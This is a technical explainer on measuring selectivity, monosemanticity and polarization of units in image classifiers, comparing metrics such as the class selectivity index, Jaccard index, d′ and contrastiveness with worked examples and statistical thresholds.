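In fc7, 1,487 of the 2,239 units had an index above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. The highest index of any hidden unit was 0.94, for unit 31 of fc7, and its precision was 0.11. Unit 582 of fc6 had an index of 0.93 and a precision of 0.01. Across all units, the index correlated with precision at 0.38, with maximum informedness at 0.14, and with recall at 95% precision at 0.09.

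Much of this gap follows from the number of classes. If a channel is on for every image in 20 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and off for all the others, then for any one of the 20, a is 1 and b is 19/999. The index is therefore 0.96, although the precision for that class is only 0.05. Since b averages over 999 classes, the channel can respond at full strength to 19 of them without raising b much. With ten classes, as in CIFAR-10, a full response to just one extra class would lower the index to 0.8.

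The imaginary channel would have the same index for all 20 of its classes, and something similar happens in AlexNet. When Gale and colleagues calculated the index for each unit's second-highest class, the layer averages barely changed, at 0.46, 0.82 and 0.83. Unit 0 of fc7 had an index of 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws, but the most common category among the images that activated it most strongly was orangutans, at 14%, so the index seems to give little information about maypoles.

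Images that draw no response also inflate the index. Unit 1199 of fc6 had a response of exactly zero to 596,734 of the 721,536 images, which keeps b small whichever images produce the strongest responses. The unit had an index of 0.92, and 59 of its 60 strongest images were Monarch butterflies, so both the index and precision make it look like a butterfly detector. But the other 1,182 of the dataset's 1,241 Monarchs were spread over the whole range of responses, and 72 of them drew no response.

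The index can also be low even when a channel separates a class well. If a channel responded with 0.9 to every dog and 0.8 to every other image, its index would be 0.06, although a cutoff of 0.85 would separate the dogs perfectly. Adding a positive constant to all of a channel's responses lowers the index without changing the order of the images, so precision, recall and the Jaccard index stay the same if the cutoff rises by the same amount.

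Gale and colleagues also checked units that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors, using 300 photographs of buses among 100,000 images. One channel of a VGG-16 network trained on scenes had a pixel-level Jaccard index of 0.15, well above the threshold of 0.04. Its mean response was 132 to buses and 16 to everything else, which gives a selectivity index of 0.78, and 45 of the 100 images that activated it most showed buses. A unit in GoogLeNet had a Jaccard index of 0.11 and a selectivity index of 0.52, so its mean response was higher to buses than to other images, but none of the 100 images that activated it most showed a bus.

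People's impressions of a channel can also disagree with measures based on its average responses. The researchers generated artificial images that activated each unit as strongly as possible and asked volunteers whether they saw a common object. At least 80% of viewers saw one for only 4% of the convolutional channels and 3% of the fc6 units. For the convolutional channels, the object they named never matched the class with the highest mean. For example, viewers saw dogs in the images for channel 183, and the photograph that activated it most showed a retriever, but its highest-scoring class on the index was "monitor".

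Gale and colleagues concluded that none of these units should be called an "object detector", though they concede that this depends on how strict the standard is. The highest maximum informedness in their comparison was 0.91, again for Monarchs, which means that at most 9% of the other images passed the cutoff. That unit is informative by most standards, but 9% of the other images is about 65,000, compared with 1,241 images of Monarchs. One standard they suggest is that a unit should have more hits than false alarms, which for a class this rare would require a false-alarm rate below 0.2%.

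### The localist criterion

The strictest standard in the comparison is binary. A unit is localist for a class if every image in the class activates it more strongly than every image outside the class. An activation cutoff between the two groups then gives both a precision and a recall of 1.

None of the invented channels is localist for dogs. A is also on for 20 other images, B is zero for most dogs as well as for everything else, and C responds equally to dogs and other animals, though it would be localist for an "animals" class. D separates dogs from the rest, but its responses to dogs are lower. It meets the 2019 definition by Gale and colleagues, which required only that the two groups of responses be disjoint, but not the 2020 version, which also required the responses to the class to be higher.

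Gale and colleagues found no localist units among the hidden units they examined in AlexNet. The nearest was unit 255 of fc7, which responded more strongly to 8% of Monarch images than to any image of another class. In 2014, Bowers and colleagues had found fully localist units in small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, when the networks had to hold several words in memory at once. Patterns spread over many units would blend in this task, and Bowers and colleagues argued that dedicated units avoid this. Localist units did not appear when the same kind of network handled one word at a time. The AlexNet result also fits this explanation, because AlexNet handles one image at a time. But AlexNet is also far larger than the recurrent networks, and Gale and colleagues allow that its size may be the real reason.

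The criterion is so strict that a single mislabelled photograph can make a unit fail it. AlexNet's final layer has a unit trained to detect goldfinches, and nearly all goldfinch photographs activate it more strongly than most other photographs do. But only 8.4% of them activated it more strongly than every photograph of anything else, measured before the softmax converts responses into probabilities. The best hidden unit scored about the same, so a score of 8% cannot by itself show that a hidden unit is a poor detector.

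More recently, Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, examined TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, using hospital emergency records with diagnosis codes as the concepts. For each code, they ranked all the neurons by mutual information. A neuron has a high "surprisal" for a code if few neurons rank as high or higher. Its selectivity for that code is this surprisal divided by the sum of its surprisals for all the codes. The highest selectivity was 0.73, for congenital malformations, and the best neuron-code pair was statistically significant in two of four prediction tasks. Most neurons were not selective for any code. The 0.73 isn't comparable with a class selectivity index, because it depends on the other neurons in the model and tends to rise when the list of codes is shorter.

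### Four ways to find face channels

Neuroscientists usually start with a category, often faces, and look for cells that respond more strongly to it than to other categories. In *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, Lado and Dobs (2025) compared four ways of finding such units in a VGG-16 network trained both to recognise faces and to categorise objects. They used pictures designed to locate category-selective regions of the brain, and measured responses after the ReLU.

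- The face selectivity index has the same form as the class selectivity index, with faces as the fixed class. Its threshold was 0.3, which corresponds to a response nearly twice as strong to faces as to other things.
- d′ (d-prime) is the difference between the two mean responses divided by the typical spread within each group. The threshold was 0.65.
- The Wilcoxon rank-sum test uses only the order of the responses, with p < 0.001.
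- The t-tests compared faces with each other category separately, and a unit had to pass all of them, at p < 0.05 after a correction for multiple testing.

A t-value divides the difference in means by its standard error, as in the formula *TopoNets* (2025) gives for category selectivity. The t-value therefore grows with the number of pictures, whereas d′ does not.

With dogs in place of faces, these three measures each rank a different invented channel first. The index ranks B first (1.00), then A (0.95) and C (0.38). d′ ranks A first (2.6), then C (1.6) and B (0.7). A single t-test of dogs against everything else ranks C first (34), then A (19) and B (5). C does well on this test because its response to dogs never varies, which makes the standard error very small. The separate tests that Lado and Dobs used would exclude C because it responds no more to dogs than to cats.

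The four metrics selected very different numbers of units. When Lado and Dobs treated every position in a response map as a separate unit, the face selectivity index labelled up to 20% of units as face-selective and the other three at most 3%. When they reduced each map to one number, d′ selected the most channels, up to 35%. Taking the mean of the map gave fewer selective channels than taking the maximum or the root of the summed squares. Only the face selectivity index rose clearly with depth, so using one of the others could have led to a different conclusion about where face selectivity develops.

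The researchers then compared each metric's ranking of the channels in the last convolutional layer with a ranking from lesions, which disable a channel to test how much the network depends on it. The face selectivity index matched the lesion ranking most closely, but the correlation was only −0.29 (presumably negative because the ranks start with the most important channel). The other three metrics agreed more with one another than with the lesion ranking or the index.

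Lado and Dobs used each of the four metrics to select 96 channels, then trained a simple classifier to identify people from the channels' responses to 100 faces, with ten pictures of each. Accuracy was about the same for all four metrics. They interpret this as a sign that the metrics capture similar task-relevant information. It could also mean that almost any 96 channels from this layer would be enough, and they report no comparison with a random selection.

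They also measured how well the metrics agreed in a second, untrained network with random weights. From the seventh convolutional layer onwards, agreement was higher in the trained network, and it increased with depth only in that network. This is probably because training produces some channels that respond very differently to faces than to other things, which any reasonable metric will detect. When the differences are small, the details of each formula affect the ranking more.

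### Class-independence and contrastiveness

So far a high score has meant that a channel belongs to one class. *CHiQPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025), an image classifier designed to be understandable to people, instead uses channels that many classes share. It usually has 50 channels and represents each class by five of them, so two similar birds might share four channels and differ in one that responds to a red eye. The channels have to be general because many classes share them, but each should still be clearly on or off.

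Class-independence measures the first property. For each channel, one subtracts the lowest response from every response, sums the results, and finds the largest share of the total that comes from a single class. The score is 1 minus that share, averaged over the channels. For an on/off channel, the value before averaging is 1 minus the precision for its most common class, which gives 0.20 for A, 0 for B, 0.80 for C and 0.89 for D.

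Contrastiveness measures the second property and uses no labels. It is 1 minus the overlap between two Gaussian (bell-shaped) curves fitted to the distribution of a channel's responses, one for "inactive" images and one for "active" images. This is different from the overlap between a set of images and a class. If overlap means the area that lies under both curves, two equally wide curves whose centres are two standard deviations apart overlap by 32%, giving a contrastiveness of 0.68. At four standard deviations, contrastiveness is 0.95. All four invented channels would have the maximum contrastiveness, since their responses are always 0 or 1.

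On a dataset of 200 bird species, Norrenbrock and colleagues report a contrastiveness of 74% for an ordinary network and 99.9% for CHiQPM. CHiQPM's class-independence was 94.1%, close to what its design implies. It uses five of its 50 channels for each species, so each channel serves 20 species on average. A channel that responded equally to 20 species and to nothing else would have a class-independence of 95%, which makes it look general, but it would also have a class selectivity index of 0.83, which makes it look specialised.

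Contrastiveness doesn't show what separates the two groups of images, which could be a red eye or the brightness of the sky. A ReLU may also raise the score, because it sets many responses to exactly zero and so makes the curve for inactive images very narrow. That effect seems small here, since contrastiveness was still 97.1% without the ReLU and one of the special training objectives.

### Scoring a channel without classes

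A channel that responds to stripes may be easy to understand and still have a low score for every class, because zebras, flags and shirts all have stripes. *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* (2026) notes that its own class-based score might miss textures and parts of objects. An alternative is to measure how closely the images that activate a channel resemble one another. Pach and colleagues (2025) do this with the MonoSemanticity score in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (a "monosemantic" unit responds to a single concept).

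The calculation takes three steps.

1. A separate network, the image encoder, converts each image into a list of numbers. The similarity of two images is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated.
2. The unit's responses are rescaled so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Each pair of images gets a weight, the product of its two rescaled responses.
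3. The score is the weighted average of the similarities over all pairs of different images.

(The published formula divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. A unit that is on for few images would then score near zero, which doesn't fit the reported values of up to 1.)

To check the score against human judgement, the researchers showed people the 16 strongest images for each of two units and asked which set looked more focused on one thing. They collected three answers to each of 1,000 such questions, from 71 people in total, and took the majority. People chose the unit with the higher score in 79% of cases. Agreement was 56%, barely above chance, when the scores differed by less than 0.1, and above 90% when they differed by more than 0.8.

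The questions covered small and large score differences about equally, but most pairs of units picked at random from one layer would differ by little, because scores within a layer typically had a standard deviation below 0.2. Agreement on such pairs would probably be well under 79%. People also saw only the top 16 images, so the study could not detect units that responded more weakly to something unrelated.

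Pach and colleagues used the score mainly to evaluate sparse autoencoders. These are small networks trained to re-express a layer's responses through a new, often larger set of units, only a few of which are active for any given image. In the last layer of CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, the original neurons averaged 0.01 and the autoencoder's units between 0.12 and 0.23, depending on the design. The gap may overstate the improvement. Almost all the original neurons had the same score, to within about 0.0002, which suggests that the score wasn't measuring anything particular to each neuron. Their responses can be negative, so after rescaling, an ordinary image probably lands near the middle and gets a substantial weight. The score is then close to the average similarity of two random images, regardless of what the images with the strongest responses show.

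The values also depend on the encoder, which was DINOv2 for those figures. With a version of CLIP, the same original neurons averaged 0.48 and the autoencoder units 0.54 to 0.62. A score of 0.5 is therefore high with DINOv2 but close to the baseline with CLIP, although people agreed with the two encoders' rankings about equally often. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, traced the difference to the encoders. The average similarity between images was 0.52 in CLIP and 0.07 in DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, and CLIP gave the highest scores throughout.

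Their alternative needs no encoder and uses the Jaccard index again. A unit counts as on for an image if its response exceeds its own mean over the training data. The unit's score is the Jaccard index between the sets of units that are on for two images, averaged over all pairs of images that turn the unit on. The correlation with the MonoSemanticity score exceeded 0.75 in 16 of 18 autoencoders trained on DINOv3; for CLIP the agreement varied more. The new score also has a baseline above zero, because both images in a pair always share the unit being scored. If each image turns on ten units and they have no others in common, their Jaccard index is still 1/19. The score also depends on how informative the other units are. *DUNE* (2026) keeps the cosine similarity but computes it from the studied network's own representation, and uses only the 100 strongest images for each unit.

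A set of images can be coherent without having a name. *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026) explicitly distinguishes how close together a unit's activating items lie, which the MonoSemanticity score reflects, from whether a label for the unit makes sense.

### A different question for each measure

The last column of the table shows which invented channel scores highest on each measure. The class is dogs for every measure that needs one, except the class selectivity index and class-independence, whose definitions determine the class. The result for the MonoSemanticity score is based on an assumed similarity of 1 between two images of the same class and 0 otherwise.

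| Measure | Question | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | If the channel is on, how likely is a dog? | B |
| Recall | If there is a dog, how likely is the channel to be on? | C |
| Jaccard index | How closely do the activation set and the class coincide? | A |
| Class selectivity index | How many times stronger is the mean response to the top class than to the rest? | B |
| d′ | How far apart are the responses to dogs and non-dogs, relative to their spread? | A |
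| Mutual information | How much does the response reveal about which class an image belongs to? | C |
| Localist criterion | Does every dog produce a stronger response than every other image? | none |
| Class-independence | How much of the total response falls outside the top class? | D |
| Contrastiveness | Do the responses form two separate groups? | all four |
| MonoSemanticity score | How similar are the images that activate the channel? | B |

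## What it means to call a channel polarized

A channel is polarized if it is on for nearly all images of some classes and off for nearly all images of the others. Channels C and D in the invented example are polarized, although their class selectivity indices are low. Each divides the ten classes into two groups without a mistake. C is on for the animals and off for the rest, and D is on for everything except the dogs.

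A channel can also be selective without being polarized. B has a selectivity index of 1, but it is off for 80 of the 100 dogs, so the dog class belongs to neither side. Polarized channels can also be very informative together even if none of them is selective. Ten channels that are each on for about half of 1,000 classes could identify every class by its combination of on and off, since there are 1,024 possible combinations. Each channel would have a selectivity index of about 0.33.

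Polarization in this sense has no standard formula. The closest published accounts describe, for each class, how many of its images activate a unit.

### Units that are on for all of a class or none of it

Wu, Lin and Tang (2015), in *Adjustable Bounded Rectifiers*, trained networks whose units return only 0 or 1. During training, each unit's response was a straight line clipped at 0 and 1, and an extra term in the training objective made the line steeper until it was close to a step. They calculated how often images from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes turned on each of the 4,096 units in layer fc7. Some units had "positive classes", whose images all turned the unit on, and "negative classes", whose images all left it off. The remaining classes were ambiguous. One unit separated animals from artefacts, and another dogs from birds, fishes and reptiles.

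Only some of the units were polarized, although training had pushed the responses of all of them towards 0 and 1. A unit with two possible responses isn't necessarily polarized, because it could still be on for half of the images in every class.

Networks can also develop polarized units without any pressure towards binary responses. In *DNNs as Layers of Cooperating Classifiers*, Davel, Theunissen and colleagues (2020) trained fully connected ReLU networks on small images of handwritten digits and clothing, and counted a unit as on if its response was positive. In the deeper layers, each unit was on for either none or virtually all of the images in a given class.

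They quantified this for whole layers using perplexity. For any image, the on/off states of a layer's units form a pattern. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of a class's images that produce each pattern, the perplexity is e to the power H, where H = −Σ p ln p. It is 1 if all the images produce the same pattern, and equals the number of images if each produces a different one. In the later layers of sufficiently large networks it was very near 1, which requires each unit to be very consistent within a class. If 100 units were each on for 99% of a class's images, independently of one another, only 37% of the images would turn on all 100. But a layer whose units were on for every image in the dataset would also have a perplexity of 1, so a low perplexity shows that images in a class produce similar patterns without showing that the patterns differ between classes.

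*Latent Point Collapse on a Low Dimensional Embedding* (2023) describes a similar result in networks trained with a special method. Each unit in the layer before the output took approximately one of two values, and the average response to each class lay near a corner of a hypercube with one dimension per unit. An average near a corner means that nearly all images of the class gave each unit about the same value, since an even split between a unit's two values would put the average halfway between them.

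### Finding the best "on" group

Real channels usually have some classes that fall between "on" and "off", so we need a way to decide which classes belong to the "on" group and how well that group fits. The Jaccard index can do this if we use the images from a group of classes instead of a single class. The difficulty is that the number of possible groups grows quickly, from 1,023 for ten classes to about 10³⁰¹ for 1,000 classes.

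To find the group of classes with the highest Jaccard index, it is enough to rank the classes by the share of their images that turn the channel on. One adds classes to the group in that order, starting with the highest-ranked, computes the index after each addition, and keeps the group with the highest value. With 1,000 classes, this takes 1,000 calculations.

Suppose a fifth channel, E, responds to fur. It is on for 400 of the 1,000 images, as follows.

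| Class added | Images that turn E on (of 100) | Jaccard index of the group so far |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 95 | 0.235 |
| Cats | 90 | 0.446 |
| Horses | 85 | 0.628 |
| Rugs | 60 | 0.702 |
| Cows | 40 | 0.698 |
| Ducks | 20 | 0.639 |
| Cars | 5 | 0.560 |
| Cups | 5 | 0.500 |
| Boats | 0 | 0.444 |
| Chairs | 0 | 0.400 |

The best group is dogs, cats, horses and rugs. These four classes contain 330 of the 400 images that turn E on, and 70 images that leave it off. The union of the group and the images that turn E on therefore has 400 + 70 = 470 images, so the index is 330/470.

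To see why no other group can do better, let class k have nₖ images, of which sₖ turn the channel on. As before, S is the activation set. For a group G,

J(G) = Σ sₖ / (|S| + Σ (nₖ − sₖ)),

where both sums run over the classes in G. Adding a class adds sₖ to the numerator and nₖ − sₖ to the denominator. This raises the fraction exactly when sₖ / (nₖ − sₖ) is greater than the fraction's current value, just as a new exam result raises a student's average only if it is above that average.

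Let J* be the index of the best group. A class outside the group cannot have a ratio above J*, because adding it would raise the index. A class inside cannot have a ratio below J*, because removing it would raise the index. The ratio increases with the share rₖ = sₖ/nₖ, so the group contains the classes with the highest shares. Including or excluding a class whose ratio is exactly J* does not change the index. The argument also works when the classes have different sizes.

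A class belongs to the best group if its share is above J* / (1 + J*), which is 0.41 for channel E. Rugs, at 0.60, are above this line, and cows, at 0.40, are just below it. Since J* cannot exceed 1, the line is never above one half, so a class that turns the channel on more than half the time always belongs to the best group.

This is a special case of a known result about classifiers. Koyejo, Natarajan and colleagues, in *Consistent Binary Classification with Generalized Performance Metrics*, prove that the classifier with the highest Jaccard index labels an input positive if its probability of being positive exceeds J* / (1 + J*). They also checked the rule on ten items by trying all 1,024 ways to label them. Here, the inputs are classes, and "positive" means that the channel is on. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, give a short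 proof for the Dice coefficient, for which the threshold is half the best achievable score. The two thresholds are equal because Dice and Jaccard rank groups identically.

The ranking works only if any combination of classes is allowed. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025), in *Principled Algorithms for Optimizing Generalized Metrics in Binary Classification*, point out that the best classifier overall may differ considerably from the best one within a restricted family. The same problem arises if a researcher wants a named group, such as a branch of WordNet, the hierarchy of word meanings on which ImageNet's labels are based. The best group for E isn't such a branch, since it contains rugs. The five animal classes as a group have an index of 0.58. To find the best named group, the researcher has to calculate the index for every candidate.

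Mao and colleagues also criticise existing methods of this kind for lacking guarantees on finite samples. With only a few images per class, the measured shares would be noisy, and a class near the dividing line, such as cows, could easily end up on the wrong side.

### Counting the "off" group too

A channel can have a high Jaccard index with its best group without being polarized. For example, a channel that is on for every image carries no information about the class, but it scores 1 because its best group is all ten classes, which matches the activation set exactly.

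A channel that is on for a random half of the images scores 0.5. The best group is again all ten classes, which contain 500 images that turn the channel on and 500 that don't. Lipton and colleagues prove the corresponding result for classifiers, which is that labelling everything positive maximises the expected Dice coefficient when a classifier's output is unrelated to the label. A channel that was on for a random 90% of the images would score 0.9, well above channel A's 0.67, even though channel A distinguishes dogs from most other things.

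The Jaccard index leaves out images that are outside both sets. That was an advantage for a single class, but for polarization the "off" group matters as much as the "on" group. One way to account for it is to calculate a second Jaccard index, between the images that leave the channel off and the images from classes outside the group. The two indices can be very different. For channel B and the dogs, the "on" index is 0.2 and the "off" index is 900/980, or 0.92.

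The smaller of the two overlaps can serve as a two-sided score. It is an illustration, not an established measure. Each side must contain at least one class, and the score is the highest value that any permitted group achieves:

score = max over G of min(J(S, G), J(S′, G′)),

where S′ contains the images that leave the channel off and G′ contains the classes outside G.

| Channel | Best "on" group | Jaccard with that group | Two-sided score |
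|---|---|---|---|
| A | dogs | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| B | dogs | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| C | five animal classes | 1 | 1 |
| D | nine classes other than dogs | 1 | 1 |
| E | dogs, cats, horses, rugs | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Always on | all ten classes | 1 | 0 |
| On for a random half | all ten classes | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The always-on channel now scores 0, because it is never off for the classes in the "off" group. For the random channel, the best compromise is to put five classes in each group. The "on" group then contains 250 of the 500 images that turn the channel on. The union of the group and those 500 images contains 750, so the overlap is 1/3. The "off" overlap is the same. These figures assume exactly 50 images in each class turn the channel on. In practice some classes would have a few more by chance, and choosing those for the "on" group would raise the score to about 0.37.

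A random channel that is on for a share p of the images scores about p(1 − p) / (1 − p + p²), which is highest at p = 0.5 and falls to 0.10 at p = 0.1 or 0.9. A score of 0.3 would therefore be unremarkable for a channel that is on for half the images but well above chance for one that is on for a tenth of them.

If all classes have the same size, the ranking by shares also finds the best group for the two-sided score. For a fixed number of classes, both overlaps increase with the number of images in the group that turn the channel on, so the best group consists of the top classes in the ranking. This argument fails when class sizes are very different, and a group that skips a large class may score slightly higher.

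The score penalizes the same false-alarm rate much more heavily when the "on" group is small. If a channel is on for every image in one ImageNet class and for 0.1% of all other images, the false alarms are about as numerous as the images in the class, and the score is only about 0.5. With the same false-alarm rate and an "on" group of 500 classes, the score would be 0.999. A channel can also score high when some classes are ambiguous. One that was fully on for 490 classes, fully off for 490 and on for half the images in each of the remaining 20 would score 0.98. Someone who needs every class to be on one side should look at the share of images in each class that turn the channel on, as Wu and colleagues did, and require each share to be close to 0 or 1.

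The score also depends on the activation cutoff. If a top-10% rule kept 100 images, divided equally among the five animal classes, channel C's score would fall from 1 to 0.2. A cutoff at zero, or between two clusters of responses, is therefore better for detecting polarization.

### Natural groups and polysemantic channels

There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten classes, and only one of those sets consists of the five animals. A channel that was on for dogs, ducks, cars, cups and chairs, and off for the other five classes, would have the same score as C. Since overlap scores use only the labels, they cannot distinguish a channel that detects one thing shared by several classes from one that detects several unrelated things.

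A channel of the latter kind is polysemantic. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* gives the example of a neuron that responds strongly to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network can represent more concepts than it has channels because several concepts share a channel. Sharing works best when the concepts rarely appear together, like a bird's beak and a car's wing mirror, because the channel's response is then seldom ambiguous.

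Class names are an unreliable guide to whether a channel is polysemantic. Dogs and rugs, for example, seem to have little in common, but both can be furry. Wu and colleagues investigated what their binary units detected by removing pieces of a picture one at a time until the unit's response flipped, which left the part that mattered most. For one unit, the remaining parts looked like wings, although they came from pictures of butterflies, geese, mushrooms, sailboats and mountains. This unit may therefore detect one thing, a wing-like shape, across unrelated classes.

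*Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer et al., 2025) proposes a three-step test that doesn't depend on names. The test is based on the idea that if a channel detects the same concept in two classes, such as two breeds of dog, the same channels in the previous layer should drive it both times.

1. Find the classes for which the channel matters. Its contribution to a class's output is its response multiplied by the effect that a small change in the response would have, summed over the map. The channel counts as relevant if it supplies more than a set share of the layer's total contribution in enough of the class's training images.
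2. For each relevant class, calculate how much each channel in the previous layer contributes to the channel under study, and average over the images. This gives one list of numbers per class.
3. Compare the lists for two classes by their cosine similarity. If it is below a threshold, which they set at 0.5, the channel is polysemantic for that pair.

One channel that met this definition responds to digital clocks and cauliflowers.

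They then replaced each polysemantic channel with two new ones, one for each class, and removed the incoming connections to each that mattered mainly for the other class. A third channel corrected for anything counted twice, so that the network's output stayed the same. On new images, the two channels responded to their own class at 114% and 125% of the original strength, and to the other class at −9% and −21%. This is good evidence that separate sets of inputs drove the original channel, at least for the pairs the test selected.

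The test is less conclusive about whether the concepts are unrelated. A channel that responds to cat faces and cat legs probably receives them through different earlier channels, but "cat" reasonably describes both. The two classes must also differ in which concepts their images contain. If every image in a class contains both concepts, comparing it with another class won't separate them.

Whether a channel is polarized is therefore independent of whether it is polysemantic. The imaginary channel for dogs, ducks, cars, cups and chairs may be both, while channel C is polarized and has a natural description. Sometimes the "off" group is easier to describe, as with channel D, whose nine "on" classes have nothing obvious in common except that they aren't dogs.

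### Other meanings of "polarization"

In work on variational autoencoders, "polarized" describes how a network uses its variables. A variational autoencoder compresses each input into a short list of variables and then reconstructs the input from them. For each variable, the encoder produces a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the decoder receives a random number drawn from that distribution. Training penalises each variable by

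½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1).

The penalty is zero if μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every input, but the variable is then pure noise. With μ = 1 and σ = 0.1, the variable transmits a fairly precise value and the penalty is about 2.3. Training therefore favors using a variable only if it improves the reconstruction enough to outweigh the penalty.

*Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2019) defines a "polarized regime" in which the variables divide into two sets. Passive variables have μ close to 0 and σ close to 1, and the decoder ignores them. Active variables have σ² far below 1. A polarized channel instead divides the inputs. An active variable may vary smoothly, for example with the angle of a face, and never switch off.

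Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes (2026), in *Unifying Latent Collapse Metrics*, compare the variables to switches. Active variables are always on, passive ones are always off, and mixed ones switch depending on the input. A mixed variable is the closest equivalent of a polarized channel if its switching follows class boundaries. "Off" is weaker here than the exact zero of a ReLU channel, since Clapham and colleagues found that the small remaining variation in some passive variables still contained information about the class label.

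In the training method Polar-FFA, polarity is a role that the designer gives each neuron before training. The method builds on the Forward-Forward Algorithm, which trains each layer to produce a high "goodness" score, such as the sum of its squared responses, for real data and a low one for synthetic data. Terres-Escudero, Del Ser and Garcia-Bringas (2024), in *On the Improvement of Generalization and Stability of Forward-Only Learning*, divide each layer into equal numbers of positive and negative neurons. The positive neurons learn to have high goodness for real data, and the negative ones for synthetic data. In one version, the layer's estimate of the probability that an input is real is essentially the positive group's share of the total goodness, so a positive score of 3 and a negative score of 1 would give 0.75. The labels describe the goal of training, so a positive neuron that learned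 nothing would still be called positive. They also distinguish real data from synthetic data, rather than one class of images from another.

The Neuron Polarization Effect that Dravid and colleagues report is also different, since it concerns a growing gap in selectivity between two populations of neurons. In communications engineering, the channels in "channel polarization" are paths for sending messages, not parts of a neural network. Each has a capacity, the amount of information it can carry reliably. *Polar Coding and Linear Decoding* (2025) plots the capacities of up to 1,024 such channels, which cluster near 0 and 1.

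## Choosing the threshold for a polarized channel

The invented channels C and D have a two-sided score of 1, E scores 0.70, A scores 0.67 and B scores 0.20. With a polarization threshold of 0.5, four of the five are polarized, and with 0.75 only two are. "Nearly all" has no exact meaning, so researchers have to choose a threshold. They have set thresholds for selectivity and similar properties by picking a round number, taking a percentile of all channels, shuffling the labels, measuring an untrained network, or checking against an outside standard, and these methods rule out different mistakes.

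### Round numbers and percentiles

A round-number threshold, such as Network Dissection's 0.04, is easy to state and reuse. On the two-sided score, it also sets a minimum for precision and recall, because a Jaccard index cannot exceed the corresponding value of either. If a channel passes a threshold of 0.9, at least 90% of the images that turn it on belong to the "on" group, and at least 90% of that group's images turn it on. The same holds for the "off" side.

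A channel can meet the threshold without being mostly on or mostly off for every class. For example, a channel that is on for all the images in four classes, half the images in a fifth and none in the other five still reaches 0.9.

A low round threshold may not exclude channels that respond at random. For example, a threshold of 0.3 would admit a channel that is on for a random half of the images. Researchers can avoid picking a number by using a criterion that allows no exceptions, as Gale and colleagues did with the localist criterion, but hardly any real channels meet it.

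A percentile rule labels a fixed share of channels as polarized, such as the top 5%, which is 26 channels in a layer of 512. It labels that many regardless of how selective they are, so an untrained network would also have 26 "polarized" channels. If the rule is applied to each layer separately, every layer will have the same share, so the results cannot show where in the network polarization develops. Percentiles seem best suited to picking channels for closer study.

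### What chance alone produces

Another approach is to calculate the scores a channel would get if its responses had nothing to do with the classes. Suppose a top-10% rule gives every channel an activation set of 100 images out of 1,000, and those 100 are a random draw. There are 100 dogs in the dataset, so the probability of drawing exactly k of them is

P(k) = C(100, k) × C(900, 100 − k) / C(1000, 100),

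where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The average is 10 dogs. The variance is 100 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 900/999 = 8.11, which gives a standard deviation of about 2.85. (The factor 900/999 is there because no image can be drawn twice.)

A layer with 512 channels and ten classes has 5,120 channel-class pairs. Multiplying the probability for one pair by 5,120 gives the expected number of pairs that would reach the same count if every channel were random.

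| Dogs among the top 100 | Jaccard index | Chance of at least this many, for one pair | Expected number among 5,120 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.09 | 0.032 | 164 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.0011 | 5.5 |
| 24 | 0.14 | 0.000012 | 0.06 |
| 25 | 0.14 | 0.0000032 | 0.016 |

A count of 16 dogs would pass an ordinary 5% test, but we would expect 164 pairs to pass the same test in a layer of purely random channels. The expected number of pairs that pass by chance is also an upper limit on the probability that at least one does, even if the channels are correlated. The Bonferroni correction requires this number to be below 0.05, so the count must be at least 25 dogs, since 24 just misses.

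The exact formula matters this far from the average. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation has a thinner upper tail, so a count of 23 dogs would pass the threshold even though its exact corrected figure is 0.20.

Calling a channel "significant" is a much weaker claim than calling it "polarized". Suppose we test a single channel for a class named in advance, dogs, and 24 of the 100 images that turn it on show dogs. That count is about five standard deviations above the average, and the odds against that many by luck are roughly 86,000 to one, so the channel almost certainly has something to do with dogs. But it is off for 76 of the 100 dogs, and the other 76 images that turn it on show something else. Its Jaccard index is 0.14, compared with about 0.05 for a random channel and 0.67 for channel A.

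More data widens the gap. With 10,000 images, 1,000 of them of dogs, and an activation set of 1,000, about 140 dog images in the set would pass the same corrected test, with a Jaccard index of only about 0.08. A threshold based on chance is a sensible minimum, but it falls towards the chance level as the dataset grows, while the meaning of "nearly all" presumably stays the same.

Knauer and Rodner applied a correction of this kind when they looked for neurons selective for diagnosis codes. They combined two tests, one based on how highly a neuron ranks for a code and one on its selectivity, and multiplied the smaller p-value by twice the number of neuron-code pairs. In one prediction task, the best pair had a selectivity of 0.62 and a corrected p-value of 0.006. In another, the corresponding values were 0.53 and 0.89. The ranking test could not have produced a significant result by itself,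 because with 2,304 neurons its lowest possible p-value is 1/2,304, and the correction multiplies that by more than 4,608. Knauer and Rodner acknowledge that selectivity effectively decided the outcome. They also acknowledge that their formula assumes independent scores, although the neurons are in connected layers and the codes form a hierarchy, so the scores are not independent.

### Shuffled labels

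The formula for P(k) applies to one class chosen beforehand, but scoring a channel for polarization involves searching for the best group of classes, which can produce a high score by chance. A random channel has a 3% chance of including at least 16 images from a class chosen in advance, but roughly a 30% chance of including at least 16 from at least one of the ten classes. There are 1,022 ways to divide ten classes into an "on" group and an "off" group with at least one class in each, so searching over groups makes a high score by chance even more likely. Multiplying the probability for a single group by 1,022 would overcorrect, because most of these groups share many classes and so have similar scores.

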